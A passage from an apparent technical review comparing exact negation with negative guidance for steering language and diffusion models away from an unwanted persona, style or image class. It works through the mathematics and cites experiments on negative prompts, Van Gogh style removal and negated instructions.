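In their tests of the odds-based sampler, they set the prior to 0.1, and the estimated posterior stayed too low to have much effect. They attribute this to the ambiguity of text concepts, but an understated prior would also lower the posterior, and their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. For example, the posterior odds for the villain's threat fall from 15 to 0.9 when the assumed prior is 0.1. The right prior also depends on the base prompt. It is probably far above 0.1 for a prompt written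 to elicit nudity, and it is close to zero for a request for a bowl of fruit.

Takagi and Sugiyama's own test shows that someone has to choose what counts as absence. They had no sample of café images that were definitely not in Van Gogh's style, so they generated 8,192 images from the café prompt and kept the 2,048 that a style detector rated least like his. On a separate batch filtered the same way, the detector still gave an average probability of 0.238 for his style. Keeping the lowest eighth instead of the lowest quarter would have set a stricter standard. The filter selects images by how they look, so it is closer to removing a behaviour than to removing a hidden source.

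### Telling the model what not to be

Schick and colleagues argue that writing the negation into the prompt, though it seems simpler than estimating π, has a different effect from conditioning on absence. Someone who reads "The following text is not racist" expects a text that might be mistaken for racist, or that at least has to do with race, since otherwise there would be no reason for the disclaimer. "The sun is shining" therefore becomes an unlikely continuation, although it is not racist at all. The prompt conditions on somebody having written the disclaimer, which is different evidence from the text's not being racist.

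By the same reasoning, "the speaker is not a villain" could make the rude speaker more common, because people would need to say it about someone like him. Schick and colleagues argue from how people read such sentences and do not test the argument with an experiment. They preferred to subtract the effect of a prompt that asks for the unwanted text, partly because their decoding rule leaves the relative probabilities of unaffected words unchanged. Their models, GPT-2 and T5, were not trained as chat assistants. A model trained to follow instructions might treat "not a villain" as a command rather than a clue about the document.

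Instruction-tuned models also have trouble with such commands. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

Some of these failures fit the argument about disclaimers. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top-choice answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In the 62 failures where the word was originally unlikely, the instruction raised its probability by an average of 0.41. In most failures, though, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. For words that were originally very likely, it lowered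 the probability by 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure.

Larger commercial models also get simple negated questions wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", after checking that they could answer the ordinary version. The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. The six open models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

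When the models did change their answers, they rarely gave an unrelated word and tended to favour particular alternatives. Yoon and colleagues traced this in open models to some components that suppress the original answer and others that promote a favoured candidate of the same type, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". Exact negation would remove "Madrid" and leave the other answers in their original proportions.

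*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) found a related kind of substitution. It compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong next word after prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right word for 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the same prompts without the negation. Adding the "not" shifted the balance towards the right word in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change which word scored higher.

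In the two models they examined more closely, Zhou and colleagues found evidence of two processes. One suppresses words related to the negated concept, as a subtraction would. The more prominent one represents a positive alternative, so "not gas" promotes "solid". If models treat characters the same way, "not a villain" would often work as a request for a hero and leave out the rude speaker. These experiments test single words and facts, so they give only indirect evidence about personas.

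## Step-by-step generation

The formulas so far describe complete outputs, but models generate outputs in steps, so a rule for avoiding the persona has to act on a partial sentence or a noisy image. Exact negation can be applied at every step and still give the right final distribution, while negative guidance generally can't.

The difference comes from linearity. The probability that a text begins with "Get" is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin that way. Exact negation subtracts a fixed share of the persona distribution from the base distribution, and the result is the same whether one subtracts before or after summing. Subtracting the log-ratio raises probabilities to powers, so the order matters. For example, 1² + 3² is 10, but (1 + 3)² is 16.

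### Exact negation, one token at a time

Write p(prefix) for the probability that a text begins with a given prefix, and q(prefix) = π p(prefix|P)/p(prefix) for the posterior after reading only that much. Adding up exact negation's formula over every text with that beginning gives

p(prefix|not P) = p(prefix)(1−q(prefix))/(1−π).

The same holds for the prefix extended by one token w. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the rule for the next token:

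p(w|prefix, not P) = p(w|prefix)(1−q(prefix,w))/(1−q(prefix)).

These probabilities already sum to one, because the average of q(prefix,w) over the base model's next tokens is q(prefix). Multiplying them over all the tokens of a text x gives p(x) times a chain of fractions in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. Only the last numerator, 1−q(x), and the first denominator, 1−π, remain, so the product is p(x)(1−q(x))/(1−π), the probability that exact negation gives the whole text.

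After each token w, the posterior probability of P must be multiplied by p(w|prefix,P)/p(w|prefix). The rule can also be written as p + α(p − p_persona), where α is the posterior odds of the persona given the text so far. Niu and colleagues used this form for their toxicity filter but kept α constant, as if the speaker were chosen again for every token.

### Negative guidance, one token at a time

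At each step, negative guidance gives token w the weight p(w|prefix) r(w|prefix)^(−γ), where r(w|prefix) is the token's own likelihood ratio. It then divides by the total of these weights, Z(prefix), which depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is therefore

p(x) r(x)^(−γ) / (product of the Z's along x).

The numerator is the weight that defines the target p(x)/q(x)^γ. Token-by-token generation matches this target only if the denominator, the product of the per-token normalisers, is the same for every text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, which brought guidance to language models, leaves these normalisers out by writing the token-by-token product as proportional to the whole-text formula.

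A two-token example shows the effect. Suppose the villain and everyone else both begin with "Get" half the time and "Come" half the time, and "Come" is always followed by "in". After "Get", the villain says "out" 90% of the time and "well" 10%, while the base model gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. The prior is 0.2 and γ = 1.

| Reply | Base | Posterior q | Exact negation | Target p/q | Negative guidance, token by token |
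|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get out | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Get well | 0.350 | 0.029 | 0.425 | 0.817 | 0.490 |
| Come in | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

The first word carries no evidence about the speaker, so the token-by-token rule leaves "Get" and "Come" at probability one half each. After "Get", the weights are 0.3/3 = 0.1 for "out" and 0.7/(1/7) = 4.9 for "well", which total 5. After "Come", the weights total 1. The token-by-token rule normalizes the weights at each step, so these totals don't affect the probability of the first word. The target includes the totals, which makes "Get" five times as likely as "Come".

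In this example, the token-by-token rule comes much closer to exact negation than its supposed target does, but it doesn't always. If the villain began with "Get" 80% of the time and the base model stayed the same, the correct probability of "Come in" would be 0.575. The target's 0.44 would then be closer than the token-by-token rule's 0.80.

Powered exact negation has the same problem for any λ other than 1. In the table's example with λ = 2, the target gives "Come in" a probability of 0.475, while applying the power at each token gives it 0.5.

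### The missing look ahead

To sample from p(x)/q(x)^γ one token at a time, a model would have to multiply each token's weight by an extra factor, the average of r^(−γ) over everything that could follow. By the earlier identity for the normaliser, this factor is exp(γD), where D is the Rényi divergence of order 1+γ of the base model's continuations from the persona's. The factor therefore gives more weight to tokens after which the villain's and the base model's continuations would differ greatly. Negative guidance omits it because it uses only next-token probabilities.

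The same gap appears in research on reasoning. If a persona types tokens at random, so that all texts of a given length are equally likely, subtracting its log-ratio gives a target proportional to p(x)^(1+γ), known as a power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power distributions to improve the reasoning of base models. It proves that raising each token's probabilities to a power, as lowering a model's temperature does, gives a different distribution from raising the probabilities of whole texts to that power.

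In their example, the token a leads to one text with weight 0.40, and b leads to two texts with weight 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole texts before adding them favours a, by 0.160 to 0.125, while squaring the total for each first token favours b, by 0.250 to 0.160. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) expresses this gap through the Rényi entropy of the continuations. When the persona is random, the divergence D equals that entropy up to a constant and a change of sign. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that the two rules always agree on the last token, because nothing follows it.

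Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared multiplying the probabilities of whole texts with multiplying and normalising at each token. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and combined the two resulting distributions each way, hoping to find physicists who were also authors. They then scored 200 completions with each method and compared the scores with those from a prompt that asked for both at once. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-text method but only 0.090 for the token-level method, which gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

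The experiment multiplies two distributions, whereas negative guidance divides by a distribution, so the size of the gap may differ. In both cases, the gap arises because the normaliser at each token depends on the prefix.

### Noisy images

Diffusion models raise the same issue with noise in place of missing words. Let k_t(y|x) be the probability density of the noisy image y when one adds noise of level t to the clean image x. Noising the base distribution gives p_t(y), the integral of p(x) k_t(y|x) over all clean images. Noising the persona distribution gives p_t(y|P) in the same way. Since an integral is a kind of sum, noising exact negation gives

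(p_t(y) − π p_t(y|P))/(1−π) = p_t(y)(1−q_t(y))/(1−π),

where q_t(y) = π p_t(y|P)/p_t(y) is the posterior given only the noisy image. The formula thus keeps its form at every noise level. A sampler that uses its score throughout is an ordinary diffusion sampler for p(x|not P), provided that it knows q_t. Alesiani and colleagues prove the corresponding score rule for each noise level, assuming exact posteriors strictly between 0 and 1.

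For negative guidance, noising the target gives p_t(y)/q_t(y)^γ with an extra factor of exp(γD_t(y)), up to a constant. D_t(y) is again a Rényi divergence of order 1+γ, this time between the base model's and the persona's distributions over the clean image given y. Metzer and colleagues credit Moufad and colleagues with tracing the gap in ordinary guidance to a missing term of this kind.

The bell curves at 2 and −2 show how large the factor can be. With γ = 1, adding noise of variance 15 to the target widens its main curve but leaves the centre at −6. Adding the noise to the two original curves first and then computing p_t/q_t gives a mixture with 48% of its weight at −6, 35% at −2 and 17% at 2, for an average of −3.2. A guided sampler follows the score of this second distribution, so at high noise levels it moves toward the wrong place.

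Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, made the same point about multiplying two diffusion models. They concluded that earlier attempts to combine models gave poor results because of the sampler, not the model.

### What guided samplers produce

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove by counterexample that guided samplers need not generate the powered distribution usually ascribed to them. With a base distribution N(0, 2) and a prompted distribution N(0, 1), they solve the sampler's equations exactly for the two standard types of sampler, DDPM, which adds fresh random noise at each step, and DDIM, which is deterministic after its random start. Both produce bell curves centred at zero, but their variances differ from each other and from that of the powered distribution.

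The theorem covers positive strengths, which push towards a prompt, but the algebra of this example doesn't require a positive strength. Negative guidance corresponds to replacing the strength by −γ. The variance is then 2/(1−γ) for the target, (2^(2+2γ) − 2)/(1+2γ) for DDPM and 2^(1+γ) for DDIM.

| γ | Target p/q^γ | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4.26 | 3.73 |
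| 1 | Infinite total | 4.67 | 4 |
| 2 | Infinite total | 12.4 | 8 |

The persona's distribution is a narrow curve in the middle of a broader one, so pushing away from it should spread the outputs out. Both samplers spread them out less than the target distribution does. When γ is 1 or more, p/q^γ has no finite total, so there is no target distribution. The samplers still return ordinary bell curves in that case, so sensible-looking output is not evidence that the target exists.

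In a second counterexample, with two well-separated clusters, Bradley and Nakkiran ran both samplers with exact scores and a positive strength. The powered distribution was a bell curve centred at −3. Both samplers' outputs were off-centre, and DDIM's was also lopsided, so the mismatch is not only in width.

They also show that guided DDPM amounts to alternating ordinary denoising steps with small corrections towards a powered distribution. Adapting their algebra to negative guidance gives a denoising step with the base model, followed by a correction towards p_t/q_t^(2γ). The sampler makes only one small correction at each noise level, so it never converges to any of these distributions.

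The mismatch can also leave more of the persona in place. For the bell curves at 2 and −2, solving DDIM's equation numerically with exact scores and γ = 1 gives outputs with a median of about −4.7, but about 19% lie above zero, on the persona's side. The target would leave about one in nine million there, and exact negation would leave 2.3%. A sample still on that side near the end of denoising tends to stay there, because the push is weak near the persona's centre.

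Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, go further and derive what a deterministic guided sampler does produce. Their theorem allows any real strength, so it covers negative guidance. In that case the output distribution is proportional to

p(x)/q(x)^γ × exp(−½γ(1+γ)S(x)).

Here S(x) adds up the squared difference between the persona's score and the base score along the path that leads to x, weighted by how fast the noise changes. Outputs whose paths pass through regions where the two scores differ greatly are rarer than under the target. This fits the table, since outputs far from the centre have such paths.

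Jiang and Ma tested the formula with positive guidance on ten points arranged in a circle. The prompt made four of the points twice as likely as the others. The powered distribution gives those four equal probability, but at strength 3 the least common of them appeared 67% as often as the most common, and at strength 9 only 10% as often. The formula predicted the measured frequencies to within about two percentage points of total variation distance. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch with the powered distribution, at every positive strength, for models that generate by filling in masked tokens.

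The statement "negative guidance samples from p/q^γ" therefore describes an idealised target. It is accurate when the model makes a single choice, as in the four-reply example, but only in special cases when the model makes several. The earlier results for whole texts and bell curves describe this target, and an actual sampler may have a milder or otherwise different effect.

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) corrects the sampler by running many samples in parallel and giving each a weight that changes as the sample develops. For negative guidance, the weight grows with γ(1+γ) times the squared difference between the two scores, the same quantity that Jiang and Ma's formula penalises. The method then copies samples with high weights and drops those with low weights. Chan and colleagues use the same general method for text, and its output approaches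 the whole-text distribution as the number of parallel samples grows.

But these corrections lead to p/q^γ, which is not the distribution with the persona absent. In the two-word example, a perfect correction would raise the probability of "Get well" from 49% to 82%, but its probability with the persona absent is 42.5%.

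## Negative prompts in diffusion models

An image generator asked for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" will almost certainly draw him with one. Koulischer and colleagues give this example and attribute the error to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers and handles negation poorly. Many image tools therefore have a second box for a negative prompt. When the user types "a mustache" there, the sampler moves away from images matching those words. The negative prompt plays the role of the persona, and p(x|P) is the distribution of images the model would generate from that prompt.

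### The formulas in use

At each noise level, the simplest version replaces the base score with

base score − γ × (persona score − base score).

The idealised target of negative prompting is p(x)^(1+γ)/p(x|P)^γ, the target of negative guidance. Most diffusion models predict the noise in an image rather than the score, but the two differ only by a factor that depends on the noise level, so the same formula works for both.

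Users usually want something specific as well. Let W stand for the wanted prompt. One version starts from the wanted prompt's score and subtracts the same difference as before. Another version needs only two predictions per step instead of three. It reuses ordinary guidance towards a prompt, which computes

unprompted score + w × (wanted score − unprompted score)

with a strength w that is often about 7.5. The negative prompt's score takes the place of the unprompted score, which gives

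persona score + w × (wanted score − persona score) = w × wanted score + (1−w) × persona score.

A weighted sum of scores is the gradient of a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so the idealised target is proportional to

p(x|W)^w p(x|P)^(1−w).

Setting w = 1+γ turns this into p(x|W) × (p(x|W)/p(x|P))^γ, which is negative guidance with the wanted prompt's distribution as its base. A w of 7.5 corresponds to γ = 6.5.

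| Version | Guided score | Idealised target, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| No wanted prompt | base − γ(persona − base) | p(x)^(1+γ) / p(x\|P)^γ |
| Wanted prompt with a separate subtraction | wanted − γ(persona − base) | p(x\|W) × (p(x)/p(x\|P))^γ |
| Negative prompt in the unprompted slot | persona + w(wanted − persona) | p(x\|W)^w p(x\|P)^(1−w) |

In the last version, w controls both the pull towards the wanted prompt and the push away from the negative one, so the user cannot adjust them separately. When the negative prompt box is empty, the sampler pushes away from images in general, which makes the picture fit the wanted prompt more closely. Adding a negative prompt has the side effect of replacing that push with one away from something more specific.

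The target can lie far from anything the wanted prompt would produce. Suppose the wanted prompt gives the bell curve N(0, 1) and the negative prompt gives N(2, 1). The target is then N(2−2w, 1). At w = 7.5 it is centred at −13, although the wanted prompt almost never produces a value below −4. If the negative prompt's variance is less than about 87% of the wanted prompt's, the weights have no finite total at this strength. Real samplers do not follow these targets exactly, so an actual picture may be less extreme.

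### A push that grows with distance

The push from a constant strength is weak near the unwanted content and strong far from it. To see why, recall that the base score is the average of the persona's score, with weight q, and the score for the persona's absence, with weight 1−q. Subtracting this average from the persona's score gives

persona score − base score = (1−q) × (persona score − absence score).

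Negative guidance therefore subtracts γ(1−q) times the gap between the persona's score and the absence score. Exact negation replaces γ with the posterior odds, q/(1−q), so it subtracts q times the same gap. When γ = 1 and the posterior q is 0.99, negative guidance subtracts 0.01 of the gap and exact negation subtracts 0.99 of it. When q is 0.01, the figures are reversed.

For example, when the negative prompt is "egg" and a half-finished image plainly contains an egg, the model makes nearly the same guess at the clean image with or without the prompt, so the sampler has little difference to subtract. If the image is plainly a street, the prompt changes the guess a lot, and the sampler subtracts a large difference even though the image had no egg.

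Early in the process, the posterior still equals the prior. For a persona with a prior of 1%, negative guidance with γ = 1 then subtracts 99% of the gap, while exact negation subtracts 1%. Guidance of constant strength can therefore change a picture's layout before there is any evidence that the unwanted content would appear.

### Estimating the posterior

The posterior odds correct the strength of the negative prompt, but a diffusion model does not output them. Samplers that aim at exact negation differ mainly in how they estimate these odds.

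Dynamic Negative Guidance, the sampler that Koulischer and colleagues propose, keeps a running estimate. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve around a predicted image. The base model and the persona model make different predictions, so the step is evidence for the persona if the new image lies closer to the persona model's prediction. The update is

new log q = old log q + (d² − d_P²)/(2σ²),

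where d is the distance from the new image to the base prediction, d_P is its distance to the persona prediction and σ is the standard deviation of the step. Suppose that σ is 0.5 for a single pixel, the base prediction is 0 and the persona prediction is 0.3. A new value of 0.2 raises a posterior of 0.20 to 0.21, and a new value of −0.4 lowers it to 0.10. A real sampler adds up the squared distances over all pixels. It starts from a prior that the user chooses and uses the latest odds as the strength for the next step.

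This update can raise the estimate above 1. The new value of 0.2 would raise an estimate of 0.95 to 1.01, which would make the odds negative and the sampler push towards the persona. The algorithm therefore clamps the estimate between a minimum and a maximum. An upper limit of 0.99, for example, keeps the odds at or below 99.

According to Takagi and Sugiyama, this sampler is exact if the scores are exact, there are infinitely many steps and the user does not multiply the odds. The number of steps matters because the update adds up evidence from the whole denoising path. This total matches the evidence in the current image only if each step exactly reverses the addition of noise.

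Sometimes no prompt describes the unwanted content, and the user has only examples of it, such as copyrighted pictures. The Safe Denoiser, which Takagi and Sugiyama credit to Kim and colleagues, works from a set of reference images. An identity about the model's guess at the clean image explains it. The base guess is an average over the images that the noisy one might turn into, so

base guess = q × persona guess + (1−q) × absence guess.

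Solving for the last term gives

absence guess = base guess + (q/(1−q)) × (base guess − persona guess).

This is the odds rule applied to guesses instead of scores. The Safe Denoiser uses a weighted mean of the reference images as the persona guess, giving more weight to references that could more easily have produced the noisy image y. In place of the odds, it uses a constant times an estimate of p_t(y|P), the density of y under the noised persona distribution. The exact odds are

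π p_t(y|P) / ((1−π) p_t(y|not P)),

so the constant stands in for the prior odds and for the density of the permitted images. That density varies with y, so no constant can replace it exactly. The push does fade away from the references, as it should, but not at exactly the right rate, and users have to tune the constant for each kind of unwanted content.

LoGDiff, the system that Alesiani and colleagues built for logical requests, gets its posteriors from a classifier trained on noisy images. The sampler doesn't need the classifier's gradient because the direction comes from the diffusion model. The same rule for "not" works for compound requests. Suppose that an image has a posterior of 0.6 for "red" and 0.5 for "the digit 3", and that the two are independent given the noisy image. The posterior for "red and 3" is then 0.3, with odds of 0.43. For "not (red and 3)", the sampler sums the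 directions for "red" and "3", multiplies the sum by 0.43, and subtracts the result. To keep the sampler stable, the implementation caps such weights at 3, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.75.

Takagi and Sugiyama (October 2026) start with an imperfect guidance rule and correct its results afterwards. Their sampler denoises many images in parallel, and each step has four parts.

1. Move every sample one step with an existing rule for avoiding the persona.
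2. Retrain a small classifier, which estimates the posterior from the current guess at each clean image.
3. Multiply each sample's weight by (1−q_new)^λ_new / (1−q_old)^λ_old, and by the probability of the step under the base model divided by its probability under the guidance rule.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, copy samples with high weights and drop samples with low ones.

The strength λ rises from zero to its chosen value over the steps. In the third part, the ratio of step probabilities removes the bias of the guidance rule. The other factors cancel from one step to the next, which leaves (1−q)^λ for the finished image. Errors in the posterior at earlier noise levels can therefore waste samples but don't change the target.

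Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the output approaches powered exact negation as the number of samples grows, provided that the classifier learns the true posterior. Their proof covers a variant that trains the classifier on a separate set of samples. It takes the pretrained model's own output as the base distribution, so it does not require exact scores or infinitely many steps.

| Sampler | What sets the strength | What it needs |
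|---|---|---|
| Constant negative guidance | A fixed γ | The persona score |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | Odds tracked along the denoising path | The persona score and a prior |
| Safe Denoiser | A constant times closeness to the references | Reference images |
| LoGDiff | Odds from a classifier | The persona score and accurate posteriors at every noise level |
| Takagi and Sugiyama | An existing rule, corrected by reweighting | The persona score or reference images, a prior, and an accurate posterior for finished images |

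### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary images with the persona absent, but the twelve bell curves that Takagi and Sugiyama used allow an exact comparison. In the table, the leak is the average true posterior of the generated samples, and the distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance to samples from the correct distribution. The oracle is an ordinary sampler that uses the true score for the nine permitted curves.

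| Sampler | Leak | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Constant strength 0.1 | 0.193 | 2.7 |
| Constant strength 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |

Of the constant strengths tested, 0.1 came closest to the correct distribution, but it kept most of the unwanted samples. A strength of 3 removed almost all of them, but the distance from the correct distribution was 102. Half of the samples at that strength lay more than 5 units from the centre of any permitted curve, and the curves' centres are only roughly 10 units from the middle of the layout.

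Dynamic Negative Guidance came almost as close to the correct distribution as the oracle, but its leak was about four times as high. Part of that leak comes from taking a finite number of steps. Increasing the steps from 100 to 2,000 lowered it from 0.053 to 0.020, compared with about 0.011 for the oracle. Doubling the strength also removed most of the leak, but it more than doubled the distance from the correct distribution, as expected, because the target is then no longer exact negation.

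Takagi and Sugiyama's sampler matched the oracle's leak and nearly matched its distance. Near the end of denoising, its classifier separated avoided from permitted samples almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. Its gradient direction was much less accurate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.17 to the true gradient. This suggests the sampler gained more from selecting good samples than from pushing each one in the right direction.

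However, the theorem does not fully explain the result. The avoided curves had a true prior of 0.25, but the experimenters let the classifier's assumed prior fall from 0.15 to about 0.02 during sampling. With a prior of 0.02, a perfectly trained classifier would give a sample deep inside an avoided curve a posterior of only about 0.08, and exact reweighting would keep most such samples. The low leak may come partly from the guided steps, or from a classifier that overestimated the posterior where few samples remained.

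Results in three dimensions may not carry over to images, which have thousands of dimensions. Koulischer and colleagues give the same caution about their own one-dimensional example, where constant guidance fails completely.

### Removing a class of images

In a test on images, Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from models of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They trained a second model on the unwanted class alone and guided the general model away from it. They used a separate classifier to count the unwanted images and check whether the other nine classes remained equally common. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

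The experiments compared three samplers: constant guidance, Dynamic Negative Guidance, and Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, varies the guidance strength from pixel to pixel and switches guidance off where the unwanted prediction differs too much from the main one. At settings that removed nearly all unwanted images, Dynamic Negative Guidance had the best class balance and FID for all four classes tested in each dataset. Safe Latent Diffusion could give a better FID at weaker settings, such as one that reduced the share of airplane images from 10% to 3%.

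Dynamic Negative Guidance still changed the proportions of the permitted classes. When it removed zeros, it produced too many ones and sevens, the digits least like a zero, and too few twos and fives, which resemble it more. This is a milder form of the distortion that constant guidance causes. One likely reason is that the experimenters did not aim for exact negation. They multiplied the odds by about 5, and for CIFAR-10 they set the prior to 0.01 although each class makes up a tenth of the dataset.

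Takagi and Sugiyama also tested their sampler on CIFAR-10. They gave it 200 photographs of planes to avoid and had it correct the Safe Denoiser, a guidance rule.

| Sampler | Planes in the output | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Denoiser, strength 0.3 | 4.78% | 20.75 |
| Safe Denoiser, strength 0.5 | 2.95% | 45.96 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama, with the Safe Denoiser at 0.3 and λ = 1.5 | 3.50% | 24.65 |

The correction removed about a quarter of the remaining planes and raised the FID by 4 points. Strengthening the Safe Denoiser instead removed somewhat more planes but raised the FID by 25 points. The pattern was similar for cats, frogs and ships.

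Avoiding all four vehicle classes at once was harder. With the Safe Denoiser at strength 0.3, 27.6% of images were still vehicles, and the correction with λ = 1 lowered this to 19.9%. Raising λ to 2 gave 20.9% and increased the standard deviation between batches from 6 to 18 percentage points. Each batch had only 128 images, and the weights became so uneven that at the worst point the batch was equivalent to about 10 equally weighted images. Selection works less well when much of the output is unwanted and there are few samples to choose from.

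Takagi and Sugiyama say their theorem does not cover this experiment. They trained the classifier with an ordinary loss that treats the current samples as free of the unwanted class. They also left the ratio of step probabilities out of the weights, because it varies too much for images with 3,072 pixel values. Without that ratio, the sampler multiplies the Safe Denoiser's own output distribution by (1−q)^λ, so any other distortion the Safe Denoiser introduces remains.

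### Negative prompts that should change nothing

A negative prompt about something that would not have appeared anyway should not change the picture. Exact negation meets this requirement because the posterior probability of that thing is close to zero, and so are the odds. Koulischer and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image model, with five prompts that each implied certain objects without naming them. For the British breakfast prompt, the related negative prompt was "Egg, sausage" and the unrelated one was "The view of a skyline".

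The test compared 32 guided images per prompt with unguided versions generated from the same random starting noise. The score is the images' similarity to their unguided versions under the unrelated negative prompt minus their similarity under the related one, so a higher score means more selective guidance. Dynamic Negative Guidance scored higher than constant guidance on all five prompts, with scores from 0.018 to 0.080 compared with −0.015 to 0.041. A negative score means that the unrelated prompt changed the images more than the related one did.

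One of the other prompts described a medieval feast, with "Kids playing football" as the unrelated negative prompt. In an image shown by Koulischer and colleagues, constant guidance removed all the people from the hall. They suggest that the word "Kids" was responsible. The example shows how hard it is to choose a truly unrelated prompt, since both prompts involve people.

The experimenters used the same prior for all five prompts but tuned other settings of the posterior estimate separately for each one. They did not use an object detector to check whether the eggs had gone, and a large change in similarity shows only that the picture changed. They also report that the tracked odds make the sampler less predictable for users. A higher starting strength doesn't always change the picture more, because the estimated posterior may fall and cancel the increase.

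### Avoiding Van Gogh's style

Takagi and Sugiyama ran a larger comparison with their café prompt, which often produces paintings in Van Gogh's style. A style detector estimated the probability that each image was in that style. The FID compares each method's output with a reference set, the quarter of unsteered images that the detector rated least like Van Gogh. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the same filter to a fresh batch.

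| Method | Average style probability | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 60.98 |
| Constant guidance, setting with the best FID | 0.224 | 82.75 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest published setting | 0.334 | 43.08 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, best FID among the listed settings | 0.303 | 44.88 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama, 64 samples | 0.276 | 33.46 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama, 128 samples | 0.235 | 28.10 |
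| Fresh filtered batch | 0.238 | 18.52 |

Constant guidance removed the style about as well as the filter did, and it ranked first on style probability alone. But its pictures had washed-out colours and distortions, and they were further from the reference set than the unsteered pictures.

The comparison is not entirely fair to constant guidance. The experimenters first subtracted the style direction from the usual guided score, but this had no effect because the pull towards the café prompt was too strong. They then put the Van Gogh prompt in the unprompted slot, which also removed the usual push away from images in general. The other methods kept that push, so some of the loss in quality could come from the change of slot rather than from the constant strength.

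Dynamic Negative Guidance needed unusual settings here, with a starting posterior of 0.05 and the odds multiplied by between 100 and 300. FID was best at a multiplier of 200. At 300, it rose to 93.17, while the style probability fell only from 0.303 to 0.289. With such large multipliers, the sampler no longer came close to conditioning on the style's absence.

The sampler with reweighting had the best FID of any method, and doubling the number of parallel samples improved both measures. The sampler used Safe Latent Diffusion as its guidance rule and again left out the ratio of step probabilities, so this also tests a practical approximation. It gets its benefit by generating 128 images together, which is inconvenient for someone who wants only one.

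### When constant strength avoids more

Alesiani and colleagues found that constant guidance obeyed "not" requests more often than the odds rule did in two of their three image tests.

| Test | No guidance | Constant strength | LoGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, requests obeyed | 90.0% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Rendered 3D shapes, requests obeyed | 87.5% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Photographs of faces, requests obeyed | 52% | 75% | 80% |
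| Photographs of faces, FID | 21.60 | 32.87 | 23.61 |

The results for digits and shapes fit the formulas. A constant strength keeps pushing even when the image is probably free of the unwanted attribute, which gives it a margin of safety. Because the odds rule stops pushing at that point, a small error in the posterior can let an unwanted image through. Capping the odds at 3 also weakens the push where the unwanted attribute is most likely.

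The extra avoidance reduces diversity. When Alesiani and colleagues increased the overall guidance weight for "not 1", constant guidance produced less varied digits and colours, while LoGDiff satisfied the request more often and kept its variety. On photographs of faces, constant guidance satisfied requests less often and produced much worse images. A further version of LoGDiff also pushes away from whichever competing attribute the classifier rates most probable. It satisfied 98.4% of the "not" requests for digits and 99.3% for shapes, so part of the gap comes from the implementation rather than the odds rule.

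Dividing by a power of the persona distribution with no baseline, as in the original "not" operator for energy-based models, gave 92.6% obedience on coloured digits after the strength was tuned to 0.07. This was barely better than no guidance.

An experiment with drug-like molecules gives weaker support for the odds rule. The sampler had to design molecules that bind one protein but not another, and a standard program scored the binding, with lower scores meaning stronger binding. The average scores were −9.01 for the wanted protein and −8.11 for the unwanted one. When the sampler had to design molecules that bind both proteins, the averages were −8.99 and −8.11. By these averages, adding "not" did not noticeably change how strongly the molecules bound the second protein.

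### A threshold in place of the odds

Choi and colleagues object that the odds are unstable when the posterior q is close to 1. At q = 0.99 the odds are 99, but overestimating the log-ratio by 0.01 would raise them to almost 20,000. Exact values avoid this problem because the difference between the persona and base scores shrinks as fast as the odds grow. Multiplying the odds by this difference gives q times the gap between the persona and absence scores, which never exceeds the gap.

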